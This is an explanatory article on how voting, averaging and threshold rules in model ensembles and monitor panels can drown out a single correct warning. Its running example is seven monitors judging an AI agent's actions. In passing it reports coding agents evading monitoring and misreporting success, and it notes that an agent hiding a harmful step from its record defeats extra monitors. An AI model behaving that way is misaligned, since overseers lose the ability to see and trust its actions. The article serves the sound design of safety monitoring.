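# How Aggregation Rules in Model Ensembles and Mixture-of-Experts Hide Minority Warnings

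## What is lost when several outputs become one

An aggregation rule is a function that turns the outputs of several models, sensors or forecasters into a single output or decision. Majority voting and averaging are both aggregation rules. Engineers use such rules to merge readings from redundant sensors, forecasters use them to pool probabilities, and AI developers use them to get one answer from several neural networks. For language models, *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) defines an aggregation rule as a function that takes K non-negative numbers, one per model, and returns a single number.

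An aggregation rule's members are the models, sensors or forecasters whose outputs it combines. Separate models that all process the same input form an ensemble, and an ensemble of language models that judge the same item is a panel. Each member of an ensemble is a complete model with its own output, and the rule combines those outputs at the end, usually with equal or preset weights. A mixture-of-experts model, by contrast, is a single network in which some layers consist of many sub-networks, called experts. For each token (a word or piece of a word), a trained router picks a few experts and blends their results inside the layer, so no expert produces a final answer of its own. *Ensembles of Low-Rank Expert Adapters* (2025) makes the same distinction. *Slicing and Dicing* (Li, Rothermel and colleagues, 2026) describes mixture-of-experts models as standard among large language models.

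### Why combine models at all

The oldest reason for combining outputs is that independent errors cancel. *Ensemble Methods in Machine Learning* (Dietterich, 2000) gives a standard example in which 21 classifiers, programs that sort items into classes, are each wrong on 30% of items, independently of the others. A majority vote is wrong only when at least eleven of them are wrong on the same item, which has a probability of 2.6% under the binomial distribution.

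Averaging has a guarantee of its own, which Krogh and Vedelsby proved in 1994 and which Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, restate:

(mean − truth)² = average of (member − truth)² − average of (member − mean)²

The left side is the squared error of the averaged output. The right side is the typical squared error of a member minus the members' spread around their mean. Since the spread is never negative, the averaged output is never worse than the typical member, and its advantage grows as the members disagree more. This result holds only for squared error and the arithmetic mean, but Wood and colleagues complain that people often cite it as the reason all ensembles work.

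The other reason to combine models is that they are good at different things. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing Multiple Large Language Models*, count more than 182,000 language models in one public library, whose strengths differ because their designs and training data do. In the text-generation tasks of *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*, the combined models were consistently more accurate than the best single one.

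### Seven monitors and one warning

Suppose seven monitors read the record of what an AI agent, a language model that takes actions such as editing files or running commands, has done. Each monitor gives a probability that the actions were harmful. Six give 0.02 and one gives 0.95.

| Rule | Output | Seven other outputs with the same result |
|---|---|---|
| Majority, counting 0.5 or more as a flag | no alarm | all seven at 0.02 |
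| Mean | 0.153 | all seven at 0.153 |
| Maximum | 0.95 | all seven at 0.95 |

The right-hand column is where the information goes. After a majority vote, a record that one monitor rated almost certainly harmful looks the same as a record that worried none of them. The mean moves, but to a value that could equally well come from seven monitors with a mild shared suspicion, which is a very different state of affairs and probably calls for a different response. Taking the maximum keeps the warning and throws away the fact that six monitors saw nothing. (Other ways of averaging the same seven numbers give other answers, some of them far from 0.153.)

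Seven monitors casting yes-or-no votes can produce 128 patterns of flags. A majority rule maps 64 of those patterns to "no alarm", even though 63 of the 64 contain at least one flag.

Some information is lost before the aggregation rule runs, because monitor scores of 0.95 and 0.51 count as the same vote. *Decision Fusion in Wireless Networks* (Abdelkader, Al-Dweik and colleagues, 2026) similarly notes that sensors save bandwidth and battery by sending a central station one bit instead of a measurement, but that this conversion inevitably discards part of what they measured.

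Aggregation is still useful, because much of its purpose is to discard the odd output of one bad member. The averaging formula shows both the benefit and the drawback. If the agent's actions were harmful (truth = 1), the mean has a squared error of 0.718, which is better than the members' average of 0.824 but far worse than the 0.0025 of the monitor that gave the warning. If the actions were harmless (truth = 0), the mean's squared error is 0.023, compared with the members' average of 0.129 and 0.0004 for each of the other six monitors. The spread term is 0.106 in both cases, so disagreement alone doesn't show which side is right.

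### What counts as a minority signal

A minority signal is an output that fewer than half the members give and that differs from what the rest give, whether or not it is right. A warning is a minority signal that something is unsafe or harmful. The 0.95 is both, and would still be both if the agent had done nothing harmful.

A correct minority is a minority signal that matches the truth. *Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) counted how often this happens when three language models from different companies debate a question and then vote. The models split two to one on 686 of 1,754 benchmark questions, and the lone model was right in 175 of those splits (25.5%). That is often enough to matter, but always siding with the lone model would have fixed 175 answers and spoiled 511, a net loss of 19 percentage points in accuracy across all the questions. These were quiz questions with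 known answers, not judgements of harm. The share of splits in which the lone model was right also ranged from 14% on one benchmark to 47% on another, so there is no general rate at which outnumbered models are right.

A minority signal can also have no judgement behind it, as when a sensor sticks at its highest reading or a model returns text that the software cannot parse. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, ran nine language models as judges and replaced each unreadable answer, fewer than 0.1% of the total, with an arbitrary label. Any such label that differed from the other eight judges' labels would have been indistinguishable from real dissent.

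Finally, a minority of members need not correspond to a demographic minority. The two are connected, however, when researchers choose the "truth" against which they score a panel. Kohli treats the majority label from 100 human annotators as the correct answer for each item, so a model that sided with 40 of them would be marked wrong. Yet Kohli notes that human disagreement on such items is systematic, not mere noise.

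### Misses, false alarms and base rates

A warning system can miss harm that is present or raise a false alarm when there is none. Abdelkader and colleagues express these errors as conditional probabilities. The detection probability is the chance of an alarm given that the event (here, harm) is present, and the miss probability is one minus the detection probability. The false-alarm probability is the chance of an alarm given that the event is absent. The value of an alarm also depends on the base rate, which is the share of all cases in which harm is present.

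Suppose a monitor detects 90% of harmful records, raises false alarms on 1% of harmless ones, and checks 100,000 records. If 2% of the records are harmful, it flags 1,800 of the 2,000 harmful records and 980 harmless ones, so about two alarms in three are true. If one record in 10,000 is harmful, the same monitor flags nine of the ten harmful records and about 1,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is true.

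Both figures are within the range reported for AI agents. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* describes 8,600 real sessions with coding agents, in which severe evasion of monitoring and severe misreporting of success each appeared in around 2%. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI's monitoring of its own internal coding agents produced about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity over five months and tens of millions of records, or at most one in 10,000. Many of those alerts came from deliberate tests, and there were none at the highest level in real use. The two rates differ partly because an alert is not a confirmed harm and the two projects looked for different things. But a designer who does not know which rate is closer to what a system will encounter cannot say whether a lone warning deserves an investigation.

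A rule that never loses a warning is easy to build but may be useless if it raises too many false alarms. Rules differ more usefully in whether they preserve a true warning that only one output gives, and in how many false alarms they raise as a result.

### When members make the same mistakes

Dietterich's 2.6% holds only if members' errors are independent. In panels of language models, errors are correlated, so members are wrong on the same items more often than they would be by chance. Kohli's nine judges, from seven model families, classified whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each judge was wrong on between 28% and 36% of 1,000 items. All nine were wrong together on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent.

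A formula from survey statistics turns this into an effective number of members:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of members and ρ is the average correlation between the errors of two members. Nine judges with ρ = 0.391 are equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.21 among ten judges built from five smaller models, which makes them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Using better models did not remove the correlation. Three leading models from different companies were right 91% to 93% of the time, yet they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent.

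Hossain and colleagues caution that the effective number summarises lost information and does not predict how accurate a majority vote will be. It still affects how to interpret a six-to-one split. If the errors of the six monitors at 0.02 were as correlated as those of Kohli's judges, the six would carry about as much evidence as two independent monitors. The warning might still be wrong, but the six-to-one count makes the case for dismissing it look stronger than it is.

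Correlation also limits what any aggregation rule can preserve, because if all seven monitors share a blind spot, none of them gives a warning. The obvious remedy is to add members that fail differently, and Hossain and colleagues have some evidence that this works. The errors of leading models had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of smaller models, and adding five small judges to six leading ones doubled the effective number of judges, from 1.88 to 3.83. The majority vote gained little from this extra independent evidence. Its accuracy rose from 90.0% to 91.5%, still below the 93.3% of the three-company panel.

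### Four places where a warning can vanish

Abdelkader and colleagues insist that a missing report in a sensor network should not be read as a "no", because the sensor may have been idle or the message may have been lost on the way. A missing warning from a model calls for the same care, because warnings can disappear at four different points.

A minority warning may never be computed. Chen and colleagues describe systems in which a router predicts which model suits a query and runs only that model. Other systems they describe try models in sequence, mostly from small to large, and stop at the first answer that seems good enough. If a router picked one of the seven monitors at random, the 0.95 would not be computed six times out of seven. Real routers choose by expected quality and cost, which could make the odds better or worse. Mixture-of-experts networks can leave an even larger share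 idle. In the sparsest models that Li and colleagues trained, fewer than 1% of the expert parameters run for a given token. The idle experts would have contributed to an internal calculation, though, rather than reached a verdict.

Discussion can remove a warning before the vote. *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels* (2026) reports an experiment in which six models rated the severity of content from 0 to 10, with four votes needed to flag an item. The models received harmless content together with a wrong message from a peer. The scores of Mistral-7B, a small model, rose by 5.5 to 7.1 points depending on the dataset, while those of the larger Qwen2.5-32B rose by 0.5 to 2.5. Because the scores rose, the experiment shows false warnings being created rather than real ones being suppressed. It does show that hearing from others can change what a member reports, and a tally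 of final votes does not record that change.

The aggregation rule itself can also outvote a warning or average it away. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) tested panels of models that look for faulty steps in a chain of reasoning. Under majority voting, 86% to 93% of the steps that the panels marked as faulty really were, but the panels found only 38% to 63% of the faulty steps. They missed many faulty steps because jurors seldom marked exactly the same step, so a sound objection often had only one vote. Pooling every juror's flags recovered most of the benefit of having several jurors, but it produced a list of claims that may repeat or contradict one another.

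Lastly, a warning can appear in the result without anyone acting on it. The maximum of 0.95 may sit in a log that nobody opens, or reach a reviewer after the agent has finished. SecurityBrief New Zealand notes that OpenAI's monitor examined actions after the fact, and that a faster one might eventually check them beforehand. Research can have the same gap. The scoring in *Reasoning Jury* does not account for dissent, severity or the evidence jurors give, so a panel that carefully recorded a lone objection would score no better than one that deleted it.

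## Majority voting and the correct minority

The main argument for majority voting is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* describes the theorem as applying to a group that chooses between two options by majority vote. If each member is right more than half the time, all members are equally accurate, and their errors are independent, an odd-sized group becomes more accurate as it grows, and its accuracy approaches 100%.

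If three members make independent errors and each is right 70% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441. The majority's accuracy is the sum of these, 0.784. With seven such members, it rises to 0.874. When each member is right less than half the time, majority voting lowers accuracy. For example, three members that are each right 40% of the time have a majority accuracy of 0.352.

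Even when every premise holds, the majority sometimes outvotes a correct member. In the three-member panel, exactly one member is right with probability 3 × 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.189. The panel splits two to one on 63% of items, and the lone member is right in 30% of those splits. Siding with the majority is still the best policy if the votes are the only information available.

If seven monitors were independent, each right 70% of the time, and harm were as likely as not, a monitor that disagreed with the other six would be right in only 1.4% of such splits. Panels of language models don't meet these assumptions, so the figure doesn't apply to them.

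### Members of unequal accuracy

Suppose that two options, yes and no, are equally likely beforehand and that errors are independent. If the answer is yes, a member with accuracy p votes yes with probability p. If the answer is no, the same member votes yes with probability 1 − p. A yes vote therefore multiplies the odds of yes by p/(1 − p), and a no vote divides them by the same amount. Taking logarithms turns this into a sum:

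log-odds of yes = (sum of ln(p/(1 − p)) over the yes voters) − (the same sum over the no voters)

The most accurate rule gives each vote a weight of ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability that the member is right, and picks the side with the larger total weight. The economists Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush derived these weights in 1982. A member who is right half the time gets a weight of zero.

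If one member with 95% accuracy disagrees with six members that have 60% accuracy each, the lone member should win. Its weight is ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94, while the others have 0.41 each, or 2.43 together. It would take eight members with 60% accuracy to outweigh it. An ordinary majority vote of these seven members is right 80.7% of the time, while the weighted vote always follows the strongest member and is right 95% of the time.

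The calculation changes when one option is much more likely beforehand, as "no harm" usually is. If 2% of records are harmful, the sum for harm starts at ln(0.02/0.98) = −3.89 instead of zero. If the 95% monitor then flags a record and six others do not, the probability of harm is 3.3%, which is above the base rate but still low. Whether that justifies an alarm depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm.

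In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Ai, Pan and colleagues (2026) extend the weights to questions with K possible answers. Their rule, Optimal Weight, gives the vote of a member with accuracy p a weight of ln((K − 1)p/(1 − p)). They prove that no other rule is more accurate if errors are independent and the accuracies are known. When all members are equally accurate, the rule reduces to majority voting.

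| Accuracy | Weight with two options | Weight with four options |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 1.50 |
| 70% | 0.85 | 1.95 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 2.48 |
| 95% | 2.94 | 4.04 |

With four options, three members with 60% accuracy who agree on an answer have a combined weight of 4.51, which is more than the weight of the member with 95% accuracy. When members err independently, their errors should scatter over the three wrong answers, so agreement is strong evidence that they are right, but language models' errors do not scatter in this way.

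Unequal accuracy among models hurts majority voting in practice. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested all 455 possible groups of three from 15 current models. On average, an unweighted vote was 10 percentage points less accurate than the group's best member on a hard benchmark and 2 points less accurate on an easier mix, as weaker models outvoted a strong one.

### Shared mistakes

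Suppose that members A and B are copies of one model and always give the same answer, which is right 70% of the time. Member C is a different model that is right 90% of the time, with independent errors. A and B always form the majority, so the panel is right 70% of the time. They outvote C when C is right on 27% of items and when C is wrong on 7%. If each vote were weighted by the log-odds of that member's accuracy, C would outweigh two copies (2.20 against 1.69) but not three (2.54), even though the third copy adds no evidence.

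*Hidden Clones* (2026), which studies ensembles of models that process both images and text, points out that a large family of similar models gets one vote per model, though it may carry little more information than one model. It proposes giving each family a single vote. This helps only if families differ in size and if errors are more correlated within families than between them. The second condition may not hold. In Kohli's panel of nine judges, the average error correlation was 0.44 for models from the same family, only slightly above the 0.39 for models from different families, and the three most correlated pairs each combined models from different companies.

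All members can also make the same mistake. Suppose every member is wrong on the same 20% of items, and on the rest each is independently right 87.5% of the time, so each is right 70% of the time overall. A majority vote of three such members is right 76.6% of the time, close to the 78.4% for three fully independent members with the same overall accuracy. Adding more members cannot raise the vote's accuracy above 80%, whereas the 21 independent classifiers in Dietterich's example reach 97.4%.

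*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) derives a similar limit for the case where a common influence makes some items harder for all members to varying degrees. The error rate of an unlimited panel is then

Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − p) / √ρ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and ρ is the correlation between the hidden variables that determine whether each member errs. With p = 0.7 and ρ = 0.4, an unlimited panel is still wrong about 20% of the time. The error rate falls to zero only if ρ does.

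Some of this dependence is unavoidable. Dietrich and List, in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, argue that courtroom jurors and many expert panels do not meet Condorcet's independence premise because they all see the same evidence. Monitors that read the same record are in the same position. If an agent has kept the harmful step out of the record, adding monitors brings no new evidence. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2019), in an article also called *Jury Theorems*, conclude that the supposed infallibility of huge groups depends on unjustified premises, but they defend the weaker claim that larger groups are more reliable.

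### How correlated language models' errors are

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the wrong answers of 349 models on one public leaderboard and 71 on another. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first leaderboard, where random choice among the wrong options would give 13%. On the second they did so 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even across companies and architectures, so using better models may not make an ensemble's votes more independent.

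The overlap was even larger in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), where the models that missed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4%, so the vote discarded a correct answer on about 14% of the questions. The four-option weights go wrong here because they treat agreement among several models as strong evidence, and these models often agreed on an error.

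Kohli estimated that the nine judges would have been about 94% accurate if they had voted independently with the same individual error patterns. The panel reached only 72.0%, almost the same as its best judge at 71.8%. Item difficulty accounted for just 6.8% of the shortfall. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% expected if they had voted independently. Asking the judges to reason step by step before answering slightly raised the correlation between them, from 0.39 to 0.46.

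Chen proves that pairwise figures, such as the correlation between two models, cannot determine how often all the models in a group fail together. Chen gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers, and all 67 failed on the same 17 problems (5.2%). A statistical model that Chen fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted a rate of only 2.1%.

The format of the question also mattered. On 79 multiple-choice science questions, at least one model always had the right answer, but when Chen removed the options, all the models failed on ten. Finding what is wrong in an agent's record is arguably closer to answering without options, since nobody supplies a list of possible harms.

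The problem also occurs on questions without a fixed set of answers. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) examined rough numerical estimates by 15 small models. Two models' average errors on the same item had a correlation of 0.64 to 0.67, after adjustments to limit the influence of extreme items.

Repeated votes from one model are the least independent. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, built juries by asking the same judge several times which of two responses was better. On 419 deliberately misleading comparisons, the votes' errors correlated at 0.944 to 0.972 for the Qwen3 judges and 0.664 to 0.706 for the MiniMax judges. The smallest Qwen3 judge was right 46.3% of the time with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five.

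That judge does worse than a coin toss, so it also violates the competence premise. If its errors had been independent, majority voting would have lowered its accuracy to 44.5% with three votes and 43.1% with five. The extra votes barely changed the result because nearly all of them matched the first. Juries of different models also did worse than independent errors would predict.

*Model Capability Dominates* (2026) tested instructing the same model to use a different strategy for each vote, such as trying small cases first or working backwards, and concluded that this does not work in competition mathematics.

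*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), by contrast, reports that committees of different models had error correlations low enough for voting to work. Chen also found a gain, but only among models of similar accuracy, where three different models beat three samples of the best single model by an average of 2.7 percentage points.

Average correlation is also a poor guide to a particular dissenter's value. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) argues that the effective number of votes can fail to reflect a member's value when that value lies in a small, identifiable set of cases. A monitor might share nearly all its errors with the others and still be the only one to detect a rare kind of harm.

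### How much a referee can recover

In an experiment by He and colleagues, the lone model was right in 175 of 686 two-to-one splits, which shows how many correct answers majority voting can discard and how hard they are to recover. The experiment used three small models from 2024 and 2025: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. The questions came from six benchmarks covering science, mathematics, common sense, factual traps and pronoun resolution. Each model first answered alone, then saw the others' answers and could revise its own in two rounds of debate. The vote counted only the final answers, so a model that was correct at first may have switched to a wrong answer before the vote.

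The models split two to one on 39.1% of the questions. The majority was right on 74.3% of all questions, and a perfect referee, siding with the lone model only when it was right, would have reached 84.3%. He et al. count the majority as right in the 511 splits where the lone model was wrong, or 74.5% of all splits. That is an upper limit, since both sides can be wrong on questions with more than two options.

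He and colleagues attribute the lost answers to correlated errors, but a right minority in 25.5% of splits is not evidence of correlation, since three independent models with 70% accuracy would produce one in 30% of splits. The correlation is easier to see in WinoGrande, a benchmark of pronoun questions with two options each. The published totals imply that the models averaged about 74% accuracy on it, so independent errors would have made all three wrong on about 2% of the questions. All three were wrong on 9%. On those questions they gave the same wrong answer, so a referee choosing among their answers could not have corrected it.

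He and colleagues trained a classifier, Minority Sentinel, to decide which splits to overturn. It uses decision trees instead of a language model and takes 22 features of each debate as input. Ten describe how the models argued, including whether the lone model held its position and brought new arguments, and four describe the pattern of votes. The other eight are GPT-4o's assessments of the reasoning, made without seeing the correct answer. The most useful features measured how much the other models had endorsed each side's reasoning.

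The classifier overturned 48 majorities, 39 of them correctly. This recovered 22% of the correct minorities and raised accuracy by 1.71 percentage points, out of a possible 10. When GPT-4o read the debates and chose the winner itself, it recovered 70 correct minorities but wrongly overturned 94 majorities, lowering accuracy by 1.37 points. GPT-4o sided with the dissenter too often, and He and colleagues suggest that it shared the debaters' blind spots.

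The gain is real but modest. It was positive with all 20 random seeds that He and colleagues tried, and removing GPT-4o's assessments reduced it only to 1.43 points. However, they chose a separate decision threshold for each benchmark using the same predictions they scored, and the best single threshold gave a gain of 1.08 points. The gain also varied by subject. All 11 reversals in school mathematics were correct, but seven of the nine wrong reversals came from a set of science and engineering questions. Bad arguments may be harder to tell from good ones in those subjects. This is a concern for judgements of harm, where arguments are rarely as easy to check as arithmetic.

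### The surprisingly popular answer and its successors

Another approach is to collect more than a vote from each member. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, ask people for their own answer and a prediction of how others will answer. Their rule picks the answer that gets more votes than people predicted.

One example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes because it is large and famous, but those who say no probably know that the capital is Harrisburg. Suppose that 60% of people would say yes if the answer were no, and 90% would say yes if the answer were yes. People who know these rates but not the answer will predict that between 60% and 90% say yes. The actual share is 60%, so "no" is more popular than predicted and wins with 40% of the vote. Weighting the votes by confidence would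 not have helped, since both sides were about equally sure.

Across 490 questions, the rule made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. It made 48% fewer on questions about state capitals but only 14% fewer on general knowledge. In theory, it is guaranteed to work only for large groups of ideal reasoners, and its answers can only be as good as the group's evidence.

The results for art prices are the most relevant to warnings. When a work was worth $100,000, individual art professionals priced it above $30,000 about 30% of the time, but a majority of them did so only 10% of the time. Each professional knew that expensive works are rare, and the vote in effect counted that shared knowledge once per person. The surprisingly popular rule corrected for this by accepting a high price when it received about 25% of the votes. Monitors that have all learned that harm is rare could produce the same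 bias, because each would discount weak signs of harm. However, a warning from one monitor in seven would have only about 14% of the votes, well below 25%.

The surprisingly popular rule does not transfer easily to language models. Ai and colleagues replaced the predictions with records of how often the models agree on other questions. In a simulation of two-option questions with four models that were 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% accurate, the rule was right 79.9% of the time and majority voting 85.1%. Ai and colleagues explain that the rule corrects a bias that is weaker in capable models than in human crowds, so the correction removes more good evidence than bad.

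Their alternative, Inverse Surprising Popularity, also compares each answer's votes with an expected number, but it calculates that number as if the other models had given different answers from the ones they gave. For example, two models might always be right while two others guess at random between two options. When both guessers pick the wrong answer, a majority vote is tied and the surprisingly popular rule chooses wrongly. The inverse rule chooses correctly because the first two models have always agreed in the past. In the four-model simulation, the inverse rule was right 90.5% of the time, slightly more often than the best single model.

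Ai and colleagues also use the agreement records to estimate each model's accuracy, which lets them apply Optimal Weight without an answer key. The gains on real data were smaller. With four strong models on a general-knowledge benchmark, majority voting scored 89.3%, the inverse rule 90.0% and the estimated weights 90.4%, while the best single model scored 91.0%. On questions where at least two models picked the same wrong answer, majority voting was right 17.2% of the time, the inverse rule 18.7% and the estimated weights 24.8%.

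Both methods assume in theory that errors are independent, though Ai and colleagues found that the methods still beat majority voting in panels with two models from each family. The assumption matters because the methods use agreement as a sign of accuracy. If the two perfect models in the example were instead two copies of a poor model, their agreement records would be the same, and the inverse rule would rely on them just as much. If only one monitor recognises some kind of harm, it could lose weight each time it gives a correct warning, because each warning is a disagreement.

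Kohli's results with a panel of judges show that this risk is real. A standard method that infers each judge's reliability from the votes alone scored 70.7%, while a plain majority vote scored 72.0%. Weighting the votes by the judges' known accuracies raised the score only to 72.2%. Across four datasets, the best stable method closed at most 11% of the gap between the actual panel and an independent one.

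### Comparing reasons instead of votes

A lone model that is right may have a better argument than the majority, but majority voting doesn't take arguments into account. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes AgentAuditor, a system that splits each model's reasoning into steps and merges matching steps to form a tree that branches wherever the models diverge. At each branching point, an auditing model compares the next few steps of each branch and picks the better supported branch. Yang, Li and colleagues trained the auditor on cases with known answers, chosen so that the number of models behind a branch would not reveal which branch was right.

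When the majority was wrong but at least one model was right, AgentAuditor found the right answer in 65% of cases on school mathematics and 82% on harder competition problems. It also kept 97% and 92% of the majority's correct answers, respectively. A language model that judged the complete answers recovered only 7% of the correct minority answers on school mathematics, but 73% on the competition problems.

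The overall gain over majority voting averaged about 3.2 percentage points. The models were small, and the gain shrank as they improved. It was below one point for the strongest model, whose majority votes were already right more than 92% of the time on school mathematics. The method also works only when an auditor can see differences in reasoning to compare, which isn't possible if a monitor reports only a score, such as 0.95.

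A trained aggregator reads all the candidate answers and writes a new one. Zhao, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The Majority is not always right*, trained a small model to do this by rewarding it for correct final answers to mathematics problems. Given eight attempts at each problem in a 2025 competition, it was right 50.0% of the time, compared with 45.9% for majority voting. At least one of the eight attempts was right 61.4% of the time. The aggregator could exceed that figure, because it can combine parts of several failed attempts into a correct solution.

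The aggregator's score depended heavily on the mix of training problems. When Zhao and colleagues trained it only on hard problems, where the majority was wrong, it scored 46.1%, barely above majority voting. Adding all the available easy problems raised the score to 46.7%, and it scored highest with one easy problem for every two hard ones. To train an aggregator for warnings in the same way, a developer would need many records that reliably show whether harm occurred, including enough in which only a minority of monitors noticed it.

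## How many dissenters should raise an alarm

A majority vote among seven monitors needs four flags to raise an alarm, but a designer can require fewer. Under a k-of-n rule, the system raises the alarm when at least k of its n members flag. The any-flag rule sets k to 1, majority voting sets it to the smallest whole number above n/2, and k can also take any value in between.

The same rules often appear as conditions for approval. If k flags are enough to reject an item, the item passes only with at least n − k + 1 approvals. *Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026), for instance, studies juries of language models that accept a generated database query only when every judge agrees. These juries apply the any-flag rule, since one dissent is enough to reject a query.

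### Weighing a miss against a false alarm

Let p be the probability of harm once all the members have reported, and suppose for now that correct decisions cost nothing. Raising no alarm has an expected cost of p times the cost of a miss. Raising one has an expected cost of (1 − p) times the cost of a false alarm. The alarm is the cheaper choice when

p / (1 − p) > cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss

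The left side is the posterior odds of harm, meaning the odds given the members' outputs. If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the system should raise the alarm once the probability of harm exceeds 1/51, or about 2%.

In the earlier example of accuracy-based weights, one strong monitor flagged a record, six weak ones did not, and the probability of harm was 3.3%. So an alarm is worth raising if a miss is more than about 29 times as bad as a false alarm.

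Kallas (2025), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks*, gives a more general version in which correct decisions can also carry losses. Investigating a true alarm takes time, for example, so the threshold depends on how much worse it is to miss a harm than to catch it. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) proves that as wrongly accepting a bad item does more harm, the best k-of-n rule for a given committee requires at least as many approvals as before, so the same number of objections or fewer can block an item.

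Kallas concedes that assigning the costs may be impossible and that the base rate is also hard to know. The usual alternative is the Neyman-Pearson approach, which sets the highest tolerable false-alarm rate and then looks for the rule with the best detection within that limit. A team that can investigate 1% of harmless records can choose a threshold this way without assigning a cost to a catastrophe. Choosing 1% still involves a judgement about costs, but the team can base it on its staffing.

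### How much each flag tells

The posterior odds of harm are the prior odds (the base rate expressed as odds) multiplied by a likelihood ratio, which measures how much more often the observed outputs occur with harm than without it. Let D be a member's detection probability and F its false-alarm probability. A flag from that member multiplies the odds of harm by D/F, while silence multiplies them by (1 − D)/(1 − F).

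If the members' errors are independent on harmful records and also on harmless ones, the factors multiply and their logarithms add up, as they did for accuracy-based weights. This is the rule for which Chair and Varshney (1986), in *Optimal Data Fusion in Multiple Sensor Detection Systems*, are known in sensor fusion. The system raises the alarm when

(sum of ln(D/F) over members that flag) + (sum of ln((1 − D)/(1 − F)) over silent members) > ln(cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss × odds against harm beforehand)

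Accuracy-based weights treat a member's yes and no as equally informative, but here one can be much more informative than the other. Suppose a monitor detects half of all harmful records and raises false alarms on 2% of harmless ones. Its flag multiplies the odds of harm by 25, while its silence only cuts them to 0.51 of what they were. For a monitor with 90% detection and 30% false alarms, a flag only triples the odds, but silence cuts them to a seventh. Abdelkader and colleagues point out that a member that flags equally often whether or not the event is present supplies no evidence, so its weight is zero.

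Barbarossa, Sardellitti and Di Lorenzo (2013), in *Distributed detection and estimation in wireless sensor networks*, rearrange the sum so that silent members disappear into the threshold and each flag carries a single weight:

ln[ D(1 − F) / ((1 − D)F) ]

If every member has the same D and the same F, and D is larger than F, all the weights are equal and the sum counts flags. This gives a k-of-n rule, with k determined by the costs, the base rate and the two error rates. Abdelkader and colleagues describe equal voting outside that case as a choice designers make for simplicity.

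The Chair-Varshney rule is optimal only when the members' flags are available but their underlying scores are not, every member's error rates are known, and the members are independent. *Optimal data fusion of correlated local decisions in multiple sensor detection systems* (1992) extends the rule to correlated members, but the extension needs correlations of every order, from pairs up to the whole group. Seven monitors require 120 coefficients for harmful records and another 120 for harmless ones. A team with a few dozen confirmed cases of harm has too little data to estimate them.

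### Seven monitors that duplicate one another

Suppose that seven monitors each detect 50% of harmful records, raise false alarms on 2% of harmless ones, and make independent errors. The any-flag rule misses a harmful record only if all seven monitors miss it, which has a probability of 0.5⁷, or 0.8%. It raises no alarm on a harmless record only if no monitor flags it, which has a probability of 0.98⁷, or 86.8%. A 2-of-7 rule also misses harmful records that only one monitor flags, so detection falls from 99.2% to 1 − 1/128 − 7/128, or 93.8%.

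The table adds a base rate of one harmful record in 1,000. Of 100,000 records, 100 are then harmful.

| Flags needed | Detection | False-alarm rate | Real alarms | False alarms | Cheapest rule if a miss costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (any-flag) | 99.2% | 13.2% | 99 | 13,174 | over 2,265 false alarms |
| 2 | 93.8% | 0.8% | 94 | 785 | 46 to 2,265 |
| 3 | 77.3% | 0.03% | 77 | 26 | 0.9 to 46 |
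| 4 (majority) | 50.0% | 0.0005% | 50 | 0.5 | 0.02 to 0.9 |

Under the any-flag rule, only one alarm in 134 is real. Requiring a second flag loses five or six detections but removes more than 12,000 false alarms, so about one alarm in nine is real. Majority voting does the least total harm only if a false alarm is more harmful than a miss, which is hardly ever true of a safety monitor.

When only one of the seven monitors flags a record, the panel's combined result is evidence against harm. The flag multiplies the odds of harm by 25, but each of the six silent monitors, which had an even chance of noticing harm, multiplies them by 0.51. Together, these factors multiply the odds by 0.44. A record that had a one-in-1,000 chance of being harmful before the monitors read it now has a chance of about one in 2,300. The flag is still informative, because the odds are 49 times those for a record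 that nobody flagged.

The right threshold depends as much on the base rate as on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. If 2% of records are harmful, as in some of the coding-agent data, the any-flag rule becomes the best choice once a miss is 111 times as bad as a false alarm, instead of 2,265 times. If a designer's estimate of the base rate could be off by a factor of 20, the break-even ratio could therefore be off by about the same factor.

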